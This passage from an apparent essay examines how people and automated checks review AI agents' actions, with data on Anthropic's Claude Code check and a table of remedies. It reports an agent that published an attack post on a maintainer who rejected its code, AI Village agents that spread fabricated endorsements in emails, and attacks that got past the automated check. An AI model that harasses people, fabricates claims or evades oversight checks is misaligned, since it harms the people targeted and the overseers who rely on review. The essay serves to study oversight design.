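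The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for software to notice too. The check later caught 89% of a set of commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, while paid testers caught 13.6%.

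In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users are the best judges of what they have agreed to, which is a good reason to follow the company's advice and keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

Having people review everything that passes the check would work badly. At the assumed rate, fewer than 2 of the roughly 9,950 remaining actions would be overreaching, and hardly anyone would stay attentive while checking thousands of them to find so few. It makes more sense for people to review the actions that could do the most harm, such as every change to a live database, even when the check has found nothing wrong.

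### The remedies compared

Researchers have tested few of these remedies under time pressure. The puzzle experiment used a timer when testing whether it helps to have people decide first, and the vehicle experiment used one when testing transparent advice. The main experiments on warnings, responsibility and evaluative assistance gave people plenty of time or set no apparent limit. In the table, "habituation" includes the more general tendency to accept the machine's answer without checking.

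| Remedy | Cause addressed | Evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to review | None directly | Too new in the EU to judge; Green argues that such duties can do harm | A full review, if done properly |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Deadline and habituation | Timer reduced resistance to poor advice by 8 points, compared with 18 when advice came first | 14 seconds more per puzzle under the timer |
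| Forced delay | Habituation | Less overreliance in one experiment that combined it with two other designs | The delay itself; makes load worse |
| Warning about machine error | Habituation | Clear benefit in two experiments, none in a third while the AI was advising; more checking but no better choices in a fourth | A few seconds, plus any additional checking |
| Telling reviewers they are responsible | Habituation | No clear effect among 93 people; older flight-simulator studies found a benefit | Almost none |
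| Explanations | Habituation | Mixed, with no average effect in a meta-analysis; some help under a time limit | Reading time |
| Arguments for and against | Habituation | 74% correct when the AI was wrong, compared with 46% | About 16% more per report |
| Planted test items | Habituation | Long used in airports; good for measuring catch rates, less direct evidence that they raise them | About 1% more items, at three tests in 300 |
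| Automated pre-screening | Load, deadline and habituation | Blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones | Very little for the reviewer |

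## What the evidence predicts for fast-acting AI agents

Automated pre-screening is spreading beyond programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's automated check would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, so users would no longer approve each action. Most of the evidence on human review comes from people who judged one item at a time, but an agent can take several actions while its user is still reading about one. How well that evidence applies to agents depends partly on how people supervise them now.

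### Supervision in late 2026

Most stretches of agent work are short. In its usage study from early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. By January, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least 45 minutes, up from about 25 minutes three months earlier.

The automated check has since lengthened the stretches that agents work without interruption. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and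 decide when to act.

People also supervise several agents at once. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so most employers have probably not reached this level of use.

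Products differ a good deal in what their agents can do without asking. OpenAI's dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. The company opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. When the user is away, a dot looks through connected apps with read-only tools, according to launch material quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). Users choose what else it can do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*).

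| Product | What the agent does without asking each time | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and most Claude apps, by default | Actions that the automated check considers safe | Some of the actions that the check has blocked |
| OpenAI's dots | Background reading, and whatever else the user allows | In OpenAI's examples, sending an invoice and requesting a refund |
| ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay | Nothing | Every purchase |
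| Robinhood's account for agents | Trades within the account's balance | Trades the customer asks to preview |
| IONCandidate | Ordinary replies to voters | Sensitive or complex exchanges |

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions by agents that other companies build on its models. This is an upper limit, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to approve and probably more that can go wrong.

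### A post its operator had not read

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. He had rejected code the agent submitted and believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting it. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward in a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had set the agent up to fix bugs in scientific software and admitted, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting".

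The operator had turned down chances to review the agent's messages. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog frequently, so that the blog could replace messages as a way to follow its work. Anything harmful the agent wrote there would therefore be public before the operator saw it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running until six days after the attack.

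No outsider has the agent's full logs, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their own part. In an earlier post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh traced the agent's public activity and found that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active at regular intervals day and night. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

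### More approvals an hour, fewer catches

The evidence supports five predictions about agents, some much more strongly than others. One is that reviewers will catch a smaller share of bad actions when they have to check more actions an hour. Patent examiners searched less when they had less time, luggage screeners with shorter time limits missed more weapons, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of prompts.

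None of these studies varied the number of agent actions a person had to approve per hour. Anthropic, for example, compared early and late prompts, so its result may show the effect of a long session rather than a fast one. The prediction also assumes that reviewers hurry when work piles up. In the laboratory queues described earlier, people often did the opposite and let the queue grow. But an agent that is waiting for approval may stop working, which gives its user an immediate reason to hurry.

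A company could test the prediction by randomly assigning people to approve either 10 or 60 actions an hour for an afternoon, with the same proportion of planted bad actions. If both groups caught the same share of those bad actions, the prediction would be wrong.

### Plans get more scrutiny than steps

People will probably examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. The direct evidence is thin. Claude Code's users reject more plans than commands, but that may only be because plans are more often a matter of taste. The better argument is that people who don't have to approve every step have more time to read the plan. This assumes they use the extra time to read it. To test the prediction, researchers could plant equally serious flaws in plans and in single commands, and give people the same total time for each. The prediction fails if people catch no more of the flaws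 in the plans than in the commands.

Even careful review of plans would have done little to prevent the attack by the agent MJ Rathbun. It planned to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes, which most people would have approved. The plan didn't cover what to do after a rejection, and the attack was a reaction to one. Someone who reviews only plans can catch a bad goal or method, but will miss an unplanned reaction unless the agent has to ask for approval whenever it departs from the plan.

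Agents sometimes stop without being told to. Claude Code, for example, asks users for clarification more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones. But Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that sees nothing wrong with an angry blog post has no reason to ask about it.

### What the software misses, people miss too

When an automated check lets a harmful action through, a person who reviews it next will usually allow it too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). This gap is unlikely to be chance. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked more like routine work.

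Applying this result to ordinary use assumes that users know no more about the action than the testers did. Users may often know more, because they know best what they have agreed to, and the check's most common error in Anthropic's earlier tests was misjudging what users had agreed to. The prediction would be wrong if users reviewing a random sample of allowed actions caught most of those that experts later judged harmful.

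AI reviewers have a clear advantage in speed, and they don't tire. An organisation could therefore have a second AI review everything the first one allows. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed, 8% get past both, which is only slightly better than the 10% that would get past one reviewer.

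An agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes, because they may be versions of the same model and rely on the same notes. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how false claims spread in the AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and a group chat. In two weeks, four Claude models tried to send charities and games journalists about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the models had invented most of the addresses.

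Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The one charity that answered, Heifer International, had turned the tool down, but one agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and eventually told other charities that Heifer was using the tool around the world. One of the agents had both the rejection and the false claim in its memory and still sent the false version. An AI reviewer that compared the emails with the agents' notes would have found apparent support for the claim, and would have needed to give more weight to Heifer's own reply to refute it.

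When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, their emails were mostly accurate at first but became false after five to ten messages. A person who checked the first three and then gave standing permission would have seen little wrong. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more truthful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate emails, while OpenAI's GPT-5 made up endorsements in the few it sent. Having another company's model review the emails might therefore help, but with so few emails this is little more than a guess.

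Some blind spots are fairly easy to fix. When the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Claude Code's check, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated check caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the check had often lacked information rather than judgement. Improving the check this way is also much quicker than retraining a thousand users.

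The material a reviewer relies on also needs protection. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) discusses a new Anthropic agent that can approve code changes under a written policy. Mawer objects that the permissive starter policy does not protect the files that steer a company's agents. An agent might then change its own instructions with only another AI's approval. Mawer would let automated checks add reviewers but never remove them, which is safer but gives up much of the time saved.

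### Sent messages stay read

Review after the fact will not prevent harm from actions that nobody can undo, so its value depends on how common such actions are. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. If that is right, people could let agents act first in most cases and repair mistakes later.

But nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. For an agent that texts voters, almost every action that matters is a message. An AI model also judged each action in isolation, but whether people can undo an action depends on when they notice it. A company can restore a deleted file while it still has a backup. Shambaugh's attacker could have deleted its post at any time, but people who had already read it would still remember it.

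For messages, the prediction assumes that a correction doesn't fully repair the damage. Researchers could test this without misleading real voters by sending some people the wrong date for an invented event, then a correction an hour later, and sending others only the right date. If both groups remembered the right date equally well and were equally likely to turn up, late review would work better than predicted, at least for simple facts.

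An organisation can also delay an agent's actions. If the software holds every email for an hour, a person has time to stop a bad one, and for many tasks the delay does little harm. In OpenAI's example, a dot found that its user had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved. A forgotten invoice can wait another hour. A campaign that promises answers within 30 seconds can't hold them that long, and holding messages doesn't reduce the time needed to read them.

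### Where speed wins, review goes

Competition will tend to remove human approval wherever the faster service wins customers. Persuasive chatbots lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people. Stockbrokers rely on limits because automated trading is too fast for anyone to approve the orders. Zach Maybury, the technology chief of the betting company DraftKings, gives volume as another reason in *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026): "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops."

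Companies also have an incentive to remove review from office work. Anthropic reports that business customers using its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. Managers can easily count the extra changes, and the prediction assumes that they and their customers notice speed much more readily than errors.

Shopping is a counterexample so far. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check for every purchase as an advantage. Users see the items, the total and the card, then confirm with something like Face ID or a fingerprint. Customers may well prefer this, because they pay for the mistakes themselves and rarely lose anything by buying a minute later. A voter who gets a wrong answer from a campaign's software has no such control over it.

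The approval may not last, however. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If, in three years, most shopping agents still ask about every purchase and campaign services that approve each reply have kept their market share, competition will have had less effect than predicted. This would be clearest where no law requires the approval.

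### Whether to keep approving single actions

Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve everything an agent does, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The testers' low catch rate supports this view, though the company also benefits from selling agents that run for longer. Anthony Moisant, security chief at the jobs site Indeed, also considers it difficult to involve people in every automated process, and recommends constantly testing whether these processes produce the intended results.

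Others would keep human approval for high-stakes actions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, lets the automated check handle most of his work but verifies every action himself when an agent is working on live systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set the check not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The Nuro engineer who uses the check for all his coding still reads each code review before it goes to a colleague. Vorwerck's article features satisfied customers, so these habits may not be common. But even such enthusiastic users keep control of messages to other people, which AI texting services send to voters without anyone reading them first.

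Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the two positions differ mainly over whether a person will do this well. Suppose someone supervises four agents that each take 200 actions an hour. Approving every action leaves 4.5 seconds for each. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible and the supervisor approves only those, they make about six decisions an hour, with more than nine minutes for each.

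Reviewers who have enough time may not use it. Participants in Yan's experiment who got fewer prompts approved more of the excessive actions they were asked about, and people tend to miss rare problems even when looking for them. Still, six decisions an hour leave enough time for slower remedies, such as showing the reviewer the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent has done. Keeping human approval for irreversible actions therefore seems worthwhile, provided the organisation plants test items to check whether reviewers catch them.

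This rule is harder to apply to persuasion, because a campaign cannot take back its messages. It would instead have to choose which ones to review based on their content. For example, it could let its agent answer questions about the time of a rally, but hold any reply that mentions a voting deadline, a polling place or an opponent's record until a person has checked it.
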